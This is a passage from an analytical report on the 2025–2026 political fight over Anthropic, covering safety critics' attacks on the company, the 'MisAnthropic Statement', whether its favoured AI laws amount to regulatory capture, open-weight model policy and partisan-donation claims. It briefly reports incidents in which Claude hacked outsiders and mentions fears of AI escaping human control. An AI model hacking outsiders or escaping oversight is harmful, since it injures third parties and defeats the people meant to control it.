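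The claim about distraction has become harder to defend since 2023. States have passed laws on deepfakes, biased hiring software and chatbots for children, which one would not expect if fear of catastrophe crowded out other concerns. Present and future harms have also become more difficult to separate. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and attempts to create malware, and researchers say someone used it to steal Mexican government data. Khlaaf's side can count these as neglected present harms, and safety researchers can count them as early cases of the misuse they predicted. The criticism of Anthropic's priorities is easier to defend than the claim that the larger danger is imaginary.

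Bernie Sanders thinks there is a real danger that people will lose control of AI. He has repeated experts' warnings about it, and in November 2025 he appeared with Geoffrey Hinton to discuss them. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause construction of AI data centres while the government sets up reviews of AI products. The bill would also give the public a half stake in the largest American AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. The Star-Telegram quotes him as saying that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the technology's future without democratic input.

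Sacks also says that AI is too powerful to centralise. He would spread it through competition and open models, while Sanders would put half the shares in AI companies under public ownership. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's share sale. At that valuation, the public's half of Anthropic alone would be worth $750 billion.

Public ownership addresses who gets the profits better than it addresses safety. A government that owned half of Anthropic would gain whenever Anthropic beat a rival, so it would have a reason to regulate the company leniently and keep newcomers out. That would be much like the arrangement that Andreessen says Biden's officials described to him. A freeze on data centres would also favour large companies, because the computing power they already own would become more valuable. Sanders can reply that elected officials,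 unlike Anthropic's founders, answer to voters, and that a freeze at least slows everyone. His plan depends on whether Congress could supervise a company from which the Treasury expected hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Safety advocates against Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. His post about resigning drew 159 million views, by Newton's count. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. In City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he said his colleagues think they have to build the technology themselves, "despite the risk", because they trust nobody else to do it responsibly. He did not accuse them of ignorance or cynicism.

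In October someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explained that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for. He doubted that the draft was better than no law, given how much state law it would override. Anthropic agreed to revise it.

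Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, then listed nine reasons to doubt the company. Among them:

- It had made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
- It was spending heavily to speed up AI research with AI, and Claude now "leads" 26% of its development tasks.
- It had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.
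- It had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a letter it later walked back.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's long reply. Amodei welcomed the scrutiny and wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the leaked bill better, but defended the weaker promise as necessary flexibility and treated the spending as ordinary business. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters against biological weapons, delaying the Mythos model, refusing the Pentagon's terms and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

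Amodei calls the strategy behind these sacrifices the "race to the top". A careful company shows that safeguards are practical, which puts pressure on its rivals to copy them. Amodei says this works far better when the careful company is at the frontier, so Anthropic must keep up in the race it warns about. The strategy assumes that others would build the technology about as fast without Anthropic, and that they will copy its safeguards more than its speed. The sacrifices he lists are evidence of his sincerity, but they don't test either assumption, because a company can give up a great deal of revenue and still push its rivals to move faster.

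Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, criticizes Anthropic in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), written under the pen name So8res. He is unsure whether it is moral to build a deadly technology because you might do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He faults Anthropic for playing down the danger, complaining that Amodei changed the subject when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked him on national television whether AI could kill all humans. This is the opposite of Sacks's accusation that Anthropic spreads fear to get its way.

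Safety advocates and the Pentagon also have opposite complaints. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that companies that once prohibited most military work, including Anthropic, now sought it. A few months earlier, the government had punished Anthropic for refusing some military work.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

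On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence public attack on the company. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the statement's signers a "rare coalition".

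Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers gave three reasons: Anthropic presents self-improving AI to the public as a danger and to investors as an advantage, it "quietly" dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The change to the pause commitments is documented, but "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy and the press covered it. The lobbying charge is more disputed. Amodei had written in October that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. His general answer to such critics was already the "race to the top".

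More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report. They included:

- **Safety advocates:** Soares, Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety
- **Accelerationists and open-source advocates:** Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "e/acc" movement for faster AI under the name Beff Jezos, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face
- **People on the left:** the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism
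- **People on the right:** Allen, Miller and Tim Estes, who chairs the Alliance for a Better Future
- **Eminent academics:** the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics

The breadth of the list is more informative than its prestige. A Fields Medal gives no special insight into a company's safety policy, and some signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. The wording helps to explain the breadth, because two camps that want opposite laws could sign the same sentence. "Self-serving regulation" can mean rules so heavy that they crush startups, as Verdon's allies fear, or rules so light that they leave Anthropic free to race, as Hendrycks's organisation alleges.

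### What the split means for the charge of a single bloc

The November statement is hard to reconcile with Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the memo's "Anthropic knot", which both treat Anthropic and the safety movement as a single operation. The statement's organiser, Hendrycks, had taken money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Another signer, Geoffrey Irving, is chief scientist of Resolution, which the same funder supports. If this funding obliged them to protect Anthropic, signing the statement went against that obligation.

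Defenders of the theory can answer that members of a movement often disagree while pushing policy in the same direction. Anthropic and most of its safety critics want more regulation than Sacks does. City AM reports that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to find ways of slowing frontier development. Anthropic and the safety groups also share a history, several donors and a fear of AI's dangers. But a safety group that lobbies for stricter rules than Anthropic wants is hardly acting on Anthropic's behalf, so critics who call it a front for the company need evidence about that specific group.

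The gap may widen. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an "acrimonious split" with the movement that helped create the company. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, critics expect its promise to put safety ahead of commercial success to face a harder test, according to McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Distrust of Anthropic is by now something that people share across the whole range of opinion about the danger:

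| Position | Is the danger real? | Can Anthropic's motives be trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists (Sacks, Andreessen) | Mostly no, though Sacks accepts the hacking risk | No: it seeks regulatory capture |
| Anthropic (Amodei, Clark) | Yes | Yes: it has made costly choices for safety |
| Conservatives who want rules (Hawley, Bannon) | Yes, for children, workers and human control | Little trust in any large AI company |
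| Critics of "doom" on the left (Bender, Khlaaf) | Present harms are real; talk of extinction distracts from them | No: safety is marketing |
| Supporters of public ownership (Sanders) | Yes | No: private owners should not decide alone |
| Sympathetic safety critics (Mowshowitz) | Yes | Partly: better than its rivals, but not good enough |
| Safety opponents of Anthropic (Hendrycks, Soares) | Yes | No: its conduct contradicts its warnings |

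## Do the rules Anthropic supports favour Anthropic?

Stigler's theory makes fairly definite predictions about a company that wants to use the law against its competitors. Such a company should ask for licences that a regulator can refuse to newcomers, favour duties that cost a small firm as much as a large one, oppose exemptions, and want something in return for obeying, such as immunity from lawsuits. A company that lobbies out of concern for the public should want to exempt firms too small to build anything dangerous, accept duties that cost it money, and keep its position when doing so becomes expensive.

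In practice the predictions overlap. Start-ups have influential supporters, so a cynical company might offer them an exemption just to get its preferred law passed. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) also count laws that companies have weakened as capture, and add that most people who use the term about AI mean only Stigler's version. So evidence that Anthropic has not raised barriers could still show that it has weakened the rules.

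### The state laws

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed SB 1047, one of the first American bills to regulate AI developers to prevent catastrophes. It covered companies that spent more than $100 million training a model, or $10 million fine-tuning one (training an existing model further). Wiener argued that these thresholds would exempt most smaller start-ups (Ghaffary, 2024). Developers would have had to write a safety plan and build in a "full shutdown" capability (Fortune, 2024). The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, from 2026, required them to get an outside audit every year (California Legislature, *SB 1047*).

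An earlier version of the bill went further, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, with the power from 2027 to change the definition of a covered model. It would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

Anthropic told legislators in July 2024 that it did not support the bill in its current form, even though an agency that could move the threshold would have suited an incumbent looking for a barrier to entry. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the company wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, the customer checks and the criminal penalties from the bill, and to allow fines only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Legislators adopted many of its amendments. On 21 August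 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

Most of the industry was more hostile. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI said that regulation should come from the federal government, as Nidumolu reported for Reuters. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had lobbyists working on the bill. Elon Musk, who later endorsed Sacks's criticism of Anthropic, supported the bill.

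Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 fits Stigler's theory badly. It fits the theory of weakened rules better, because several of its amendments would have reduced its own legal exposure. The customer checks would also have burdened Amazon and Google, which had invested in Anthropic. The AI Now Institute, which considered even SB 1047 narrow, complained that large parts of the industry had fought it "with all their might". Anthropic fought the bill less hard than its rivals did, but its amendments made the bill less strict.

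Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which required much less than SB 1047. Large developers have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while SB 53 requires them to disclose whether they can. The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to protect start-ups, which the final law raised to $500 million. Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back the law. Under the enacted text, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a shorter report on it and tell the state about critical incidents.

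SB 53 cost Anthropic little, because it was already publishing a safety framework and reports on its models. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while the law requires "competitors . . . to be operating at that level". That is a better commercial explanation of Anthropic's support for SB 53 than hostility to start-ups. But the competitors who would have to catch up are other large companies, and OpenAI and Google already published similar frameworks. Someone concerned about safety would also want the law to hold careless developers to a minimum standard.

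Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53 and the two state laws that followed it, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic would earn that much in about eight minutes at its August 2026 pace. The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

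| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Developers spending over $100M to train a model or $10M to fine-tune one | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Against at first, then mildly in favour |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500M | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | In favour |
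| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500M | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | In favour |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | In favour |
| Anthropic's federal proposal (June 2026) | Developers of very large models with AI revenue over $500M or research spending over $1B | Testing, outside evaluation, possible power to block models | Its own proposal |

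### What a fixed cost does to smaller firms

Suppose a law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and costs every company it covers a hypothetical $5 million a year in lawyers, auditors and paperwork. The largest revenue in the table below is the annualized revenue Anthropic had reached by August 2026, which Kahn reported, citing Bloomberg.

| Annual revenue | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
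|---|---|---|
| $400 million | None | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $3.5 billion | $5 million | 0.14% |
| $65 billion | $5 million | Under 0.01% |

The start-ups in Sacks's complaint pay nothing under such a law. If anything, they gain a little, because their larger competitors have a new expense. The charge that these rules crush small companies is therefore wrong for laws with the thresholds Anthropic has supported.

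A company just above the $500 million threshold has more reason to complain. Compliance takes up about 130 times as large a share of its revenue as it does for a company earning $65 billion. Growing from $499 million to $501 million also adds $5 million in costs for only $2 million in sales. A mid-sized company like this might one day threaten Anthropic, and the revenue threshold no longer exempts it.

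The step matters less the faster a company grows. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic's annual revenue pace had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. If a challenger grew sevenfold from $500 million over the same period, its burden would fall from 1% of revenue to 0.14%. A challenger that stalled at $600 million would keep paying 0.8%, which would be a nuisance but probably wouldn't be what put it out of business.

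The result depends heavily on the assumed cost. If the law cost $50 million a year, the challenger would pay 10% of its revenue and the giant still less than 0.1%, and Sacks's argument would be much stronger. The chief executives' estimates that Buchanan recalled suggest that publishing a safety framework costs closer to the lower figure, though annual audits cost more. Amodei has also given a reason to expect waste, writing in June 2026 that when a company follows a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of its compliance effort.

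If developers had to wait for a regulator before each release, the delay could cost them far more than paperwork and legal bills. A challenger that spends $1 billion a year on research would spend about $83 million during a one-month wait, and it would have less cash than Anthropic to survive on. None of the state laws in force makes developers wait for approval.

Kahn accepts that large companies can comply with rules more easily, but he doubts that this proves much. San Francisco's restaurants are heavily regulated, and chains cope with this better than family businesses do, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is evidence against the claim that regulation always leads to monopoly. It is less reassuring about frontier AI, where computing costs have already limited the field to a handful of companies and losing one challenger would matter much more than losing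 one restaurant.

### The moratorium and federal preemption

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, would have saved Anthropic money and spared it from complying with fifty sets of rules. Amodei opposed it that June in a newspaper article, *In 10 years, all bets are off*. He argued that without a federal plan, the moratorium would be "the worst of both worlds", with no action by the states and no national policy to fall back on. He asked for a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test for risks.

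The accusers can reasonably reply that a large developer might welcome the patchwork of laws that remained, because fifty different laws are harder to comply with for a company with few lawyers. This argument applies to laws on hiring software or chatbots, which often cover small companies. It applies much less to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were written for the largest developers.

In December 2025 Trump continued the White House's push against state AI laws by ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court and urging Congress to override them. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that six months earlier most of the industry had still wanted Washington to override every state AI law with no apparent federal replacement. Anthropic instead called on Congress in June 2026 not to block state rules unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters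 report in the Miami Herald.

The details of that position count against the commercial accusation. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal law should displace state law only on specific subjects such as catastrophic-risk testing, and only if it was at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures. A developer that obeyed the federal rules could still be sued under state law, whereas a company hoping to profit from regulation would normally bargain for immunity. The proposal also would not change product liability, which is Sacks's preferred remedy.

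### Anthropic's proposal for a federal regulator

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to:

- test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research
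- publish a risk report at least every six months
- report critical incidents within 15 days
- hire an independent evaluator, who would see unredacted reports and publish a review.

Under the framework, fines would rise with a company's global revenue, so they would cost Anthropic far more than New York's $1 million fine. The framework also offers several ways to let an agency block dangerous models, and it suggests exploring licences for evaluators.

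A power to block models is the closest Anthropic has come to asking for the kind of licence that Stigler described. Amodei compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies that aircraft are safe. Critics of capture prefer to cite the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major long-distance airline in 40 years, according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News. That board could reject an airline because the public did not need it. Anthropic's framework is closer to the aviation safety model, since an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and developers could challenge it in court. But few companies make large airliners, and safety certification can be expensive enough to protect incumbents.

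The clause about research spending would cover challengers that the revenue test exempts. A start-up that raised several billion dollars and spent one billion on research would come under the framework before it sold anything. Supporters can argue that such a company could build a dangerous model. But Amodei's claim two months later that his proposals favour smaller competitors is less true of this start-up than of any other.

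The proposal's timing would be odd for an attempt at capture, which works when a company expects friendly regulators. Three months before Anthropic published the framework, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and within weeks of publication the government forced it to take two models offline. A company planning to control its regulator would not ask for one at such a moment unless it was thinking of later administrations. That remains possible, because agencies outlast presidents.

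Anthropic's views changed as it grew, which is harder for it to defend. In 2024 it wanted to remove a new agency from SB 1047, and in 2026, when it was far larger, it proposed giving an agency greater powers. Amodei says that in 2024 nobody knew what the risks would look like and a transparency law was the right way to find out. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview has since proved the danger to cybersecurity. His explanation is plausible, but Anthropic's revenue rose along with its models' abilities, so a commercial motive would also explain the change.

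By then OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, publishing a federal blueprint that included both. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that these requirements depend on testing methods that do not yet exist. Whoever develops those methods will have considerable influence over who passes, and the leading laboratories are the obvious candidates.

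### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy in January and February 2024, leaving out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using policy to affect competition. One said that regulatory barriers to entry don't apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training keeps newcomers out anyway. Another said AI companies were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not managed to make money from their products.

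The second reason no longer holds. Anthropic now earns billions, so a 2024 interview about companies without profitable products is weak evidence of its present incentives. The sample was also small, and the accusers would point out that RAND's ethics committee approved the study and that RAND had received money from Open Philanthropy. But most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against making the accusation while the rules are still under debate. They also question the sincerity of companies that make the accusation in their own interest, and cite Andreessen as one example.

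The specialists thought companies had most influence over what policymakers discuss, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, while direct lobbying came up in 13. Anthropic lobbies directly, and its warnings also affect which dangers legislators think about, even if every warning is true.

Studies of larger samples also find companies mostly resisting rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 cases that matched known patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation, which is close to what Sacks and Andreessen say. The study counts this argument as a sign of capture whether or not a particular rule would stifle innovation, so the finding doesn't show that they are wrong.

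*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on AI sent to federal agencies by companies, universities and others. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, which would be surprising if they were overwhelming officials with technical material. However, public comments don't capture private lobbying, such as briefings and shared draft bills.

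Groups other than AI companies could also gain influence over a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens would have reasons to sway a central AI regulator. So an agency that Anthropic proposed in good faith might protect hospitals or law firms from AI.

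### Rules with a corporate father

The conservative columnist Timothy Carney thinks the word "capture" is too generous. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that big business has no need to capture AI regulations because it created them and already controls them. The term used in his headline is "regulatory robbery".

Carney's version avoids a weakness in Sacks's. Capture suggests that a regulator first served the public and later came to serve the industry, and American AI regulation is too new for that to have happened. Carney needs to show only that companies helped write the rules, and Anthropic plainly did. It proposed an early form of SB 53's exemption, reshaped SB 1047 and drafted its own federal framework. It has also named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its chief global affairs officer. He had helped lead the expert group whose 2025 report informed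 SB 53.

However, Anthropic was at most one of several originators of the rules. Wiener introduced SB 1047 without its support, and the other large companies opposed the bill. Carney's use of the plural fits 2026 better, when OpenAI had its own blueprint. Even then, the accusation requires that the rules harmed someone. Start-ups below the thresholds have lost nothing, and a company can help to write a rule that costs it money. Those most plausibly harmed are the mid-sized challengers and the developers of open-weight models.

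### Chips and open-weight models

The Washington Examiner column *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* accuses Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" behind it. It counts export controls on Nvidia chips among the barriers, and says competitors rely on those chips. But American competitors can still buy them, and may find them easier to get if Chinese companies can't. The controls do hurt Nvidia and Chinese developers. They could also hurt American start-ups that build products on cheap Chinese models, and no revenue threshold would protect those start-ups.

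This question became pressing in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and American officials considered restrictions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies responded by signing a letter in defence of open-weight models. The signatories argued that concentrating AI in a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure, while open models let outsiders find and fix flaws. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed, and Google and OpenAI joined after initially holding back. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout and reported that Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business.

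In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He proposed three measures instead:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China
- stopping "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on huge numbers of answers from a better one
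- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Each of these measures would hinder the developers of Kimi K3, and the one against distillation would also protect Anthropic's models from imitation. The testing requirement could produce different results for a closed model and an open one with exactly the same abilities, even though it looks neutral. Under the June framework, an agency could act against a model that remained too dangerous even with its safeguards in place. Amodei says it is very difficult to put safeguards on an open-weight model or monitor its use, and nobody can withdraw it after release.

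His July statement also changed who would be exempt. The June framework applied only to developers with large revenues or research budgets, although it left open the possibility of a threshold based on capability later. In July he wanted tests for every sufficiently capable model, which would include a powerful open-weight model from a small company that the June framework would have exempted. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had suspected such an outcome since Anthropic reported an AI-powered cyberattack in 2025. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he told a senator worried by the report, according to Fortune.

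This is the hardest case to judge because concern for safety and commercial self-interest would lead to the same policy. If a model can help someone make a virus, the public is worse off if the model can't be recalled. Anyone who believed this would want tests that are harder for open models to pass, whether or not they owned shares in Anthropic. The letter's signers have interests too, as Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

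Amodei's position contains some evidence of good faith. He wants to exempt less capable models entirely, and he cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on ways to make open-weight models safer, which would help competitors pass the tests. Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they also sell closed models, so an interest in closed models can't be the whole reason Anthropic refused. But both rivals release some open-weight models, so their interests differ from Anthropic's.

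Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Anthropic does have this financial motive, because cheap open models would make it harder to charge enough to pay for its computing deals. But having a motive doesn't show that the company acted on it. On Doescher's account, Anthropic should have sided with the officials who were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, since a ban would have served its revenue more directly than anything Amodei proposed. Instead, Amodei publicly argued against the ban.

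### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Private documents would be the most useful evidence, because Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less supportive of AI regulation in private than in public. The best example so far is the draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026. Safety advocates thought it too weak, which suggests that Anthropic was trying to limit its own obligations more than to burden start-ups. Internal messages about which competitors a threshold would catch would be far more damaging to Anthropic.

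The state laws will also produce evidence. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and developers know how much they have spent complying with it. If compliance costs a company just above the $500 million threshold a few million dollars, the premise about fixed costs will look weak for transparency laws. If investors start to avoid companies approaching the threshold, or those companies sell themselves to larger ones to escape the law's duties, Sacks will have a much better case.

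Another test is whether Anthropic would support a rule that helped its competitors and did little for safety. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, propose such a rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell start-ups access to their models and also compete with those start-ups' products. The proposal would forbid the three companies to hinder a competitor through worse prices, speed or service. Anthropic's support would be hard to explain as self-interest, but its opposition would not prove that its safety proposals were insincere, since a company can care about safety and also want to protect its profits.

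Open-weight models may provide the clearest test of Anthropic's motives. Amodei says that whether these models are too dangerous should be tested, not assumed. Sooner or later a competitor will release one that passes and takes customers from Claude. If Anthropic then asked for stricter tests without new evidence of danger, the commercial explanation for its position would be much more convincing than it is now.

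## What donations, hires and campaign spending show

American campaigns have to disclose their donors, so the partisan accusation is easier to check than most claims about Anthropic's motives. Proving it requires evidence that the company uses its money, staff or influence to help the Democratic Party win, not just that people who work there vote for Democrats.

### The $174 million figure

The accusers' main financial evidence appeared before Sacks made his accusation. In early September 2025, more than a month before his first post about Anthropic, Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reported that the company's chief executive, board members and investors had given the party more than $174 million "in recent election cycles". It named five people:

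| Donor | Amount itemised | Connection to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $38 million | Early investor |
| Reed Hastings | Over $20 million | Board member since May 2025 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | $5.6 million | Former investor, through FTX |
| Dario Amodei | Over $214,000 | Chief executive and co-founder |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google | No figure | Early investor, through his family office |

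These sums come to about $64 million. The other $110 million, nearly two-thirds of the total, has no named donor. Amodei's share is about 0.1%.

Moskovitz may have given much of the missing money in earlier elections. In 2016 he gave $35 million to Hillary Clinton and her allies, according to The Forward. The encyclopedia article *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the contributions listed under Asana, his software company, at around $45 million for the 2020 elections, nearly all from him and his wife. Its figure for 2024 is $10 million higher than the Examiner's. Together these amounts would account for $90 million of the gap. The rest could have come from Schmidt or from other gifts by Bankman-Fried.

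But $80 million of that $90 million predates Anthropic's founding in 2021, so it is weak evidence about the company. Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz* used Federal Election Commission figures to trace at least $23 million of the 2020 money to Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Joe Biden. Moskovitz was trying to defeat Trump. Bankman-Fried's $5.6 million also went to Biden's 2020 campaign.

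In 2026 Breitbart, a conservative news site, put the total at $200 million. This figure has the same problem and is harder to reach without the older donations. Moskovitz's $48 million in 2024, all of Hastings's $20 million and Amodei's $214,000 add up to about $68 million, roughly a third of Breitbart's figure.

### Who counts as a backer

The word "backer" covers people with very different connections to the company. Bankman-Fried no longer had any connection to it by September 2025. FTX had sold its stake in 2024 for $884 million to repay its customers, according to Fortune (2025). The Examiner described him as "now facing fraud charges", but a jury had convicted him almost two years earlier.

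As a board member, Hastings had some influence over Anthropic. But he was already well known as a Democratic donor when he joined, so his donations are evidence of what sort of person Anthropic was willing to appoint, not of anything he did for the company.

Moskovitz is the hardest case because he was both an early backer of Anthropic and the main donor behind the grants to AI safety groups. In early 2025 he moved his stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. The stake was less than 1% of the company at its valuation that year, which is too small to let him direct the company.

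Amazon and Google have invested far more in Anthropic than Moskovitz did. If an investor's donations reflect Anthropic's politics, then donations to Republicans by Amazon and Google executives should count too, but the Examiner counted only donations to Democrats.

A better test is to look at the people who control the company. Under its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, the co-founders keep their narrow majority of general shareholder votes, and strategic business partners mainly hold shares with no vote. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, lists the seven people who share the founders' votes: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They own much less of the company than they control. Forbes estimated that each had about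 1.8% of it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

The Examiner's list includes one of those seven people and none of the trustees. The other six may also give to Democrats. If they do, an accuser could add up their donations to get a much more relevant, though probably far smaller, number.

The article's headline also linked the donations to the government's decision in August 2025 to approve Anthropic as an AI supplier. The link is hard to see, since giving money to Democrats is unlikely to help a company win business from the Trump administration. The General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, approved OpenAI and Google at the same time.

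### Amodei, Altman and Trump

Amodei endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, and over the years he had donated to Biden, Clinton and the Democratic National Committee, among others. The Washington Examiner quotes him calling Trump a "serious and legitimate threat to the rule of law". He also compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a pre-election Facebook post that he later deleted.

A former Trump official told the Examiner that Anthropic had "the only CEO who was so brazen" as to call the president such names. The same article contradicts this, reporting that Sam Altman of OpenAI once compared Trump to Hitler. Altman was also a Democratic donor. He gave $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign, nearly as much as the Examiner found Amodei had given in total. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, criticised Trump's 2017 immigration ban.

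After Trump announced Stargate, an AI venture involving OpenAI, Altman wrote that watching Trump more carefully "has really changed my perspective". He went with Trump to the Middle East in 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Nobody in the White House accused OpenAI of being a Democratic front. Sacks and Andreessen had supported Clinton in 2016.

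Officials can reasonably trust Altman, who says he has changed his mind about Trump, more than Amodei, who hasn't. But if that was their reason, they were objecting to Amodei's opinion of Trump and not to his donations, which Altman had matched. Many Republicans have disliked Trump without working for the Democrats, and a chief executive can do the same.

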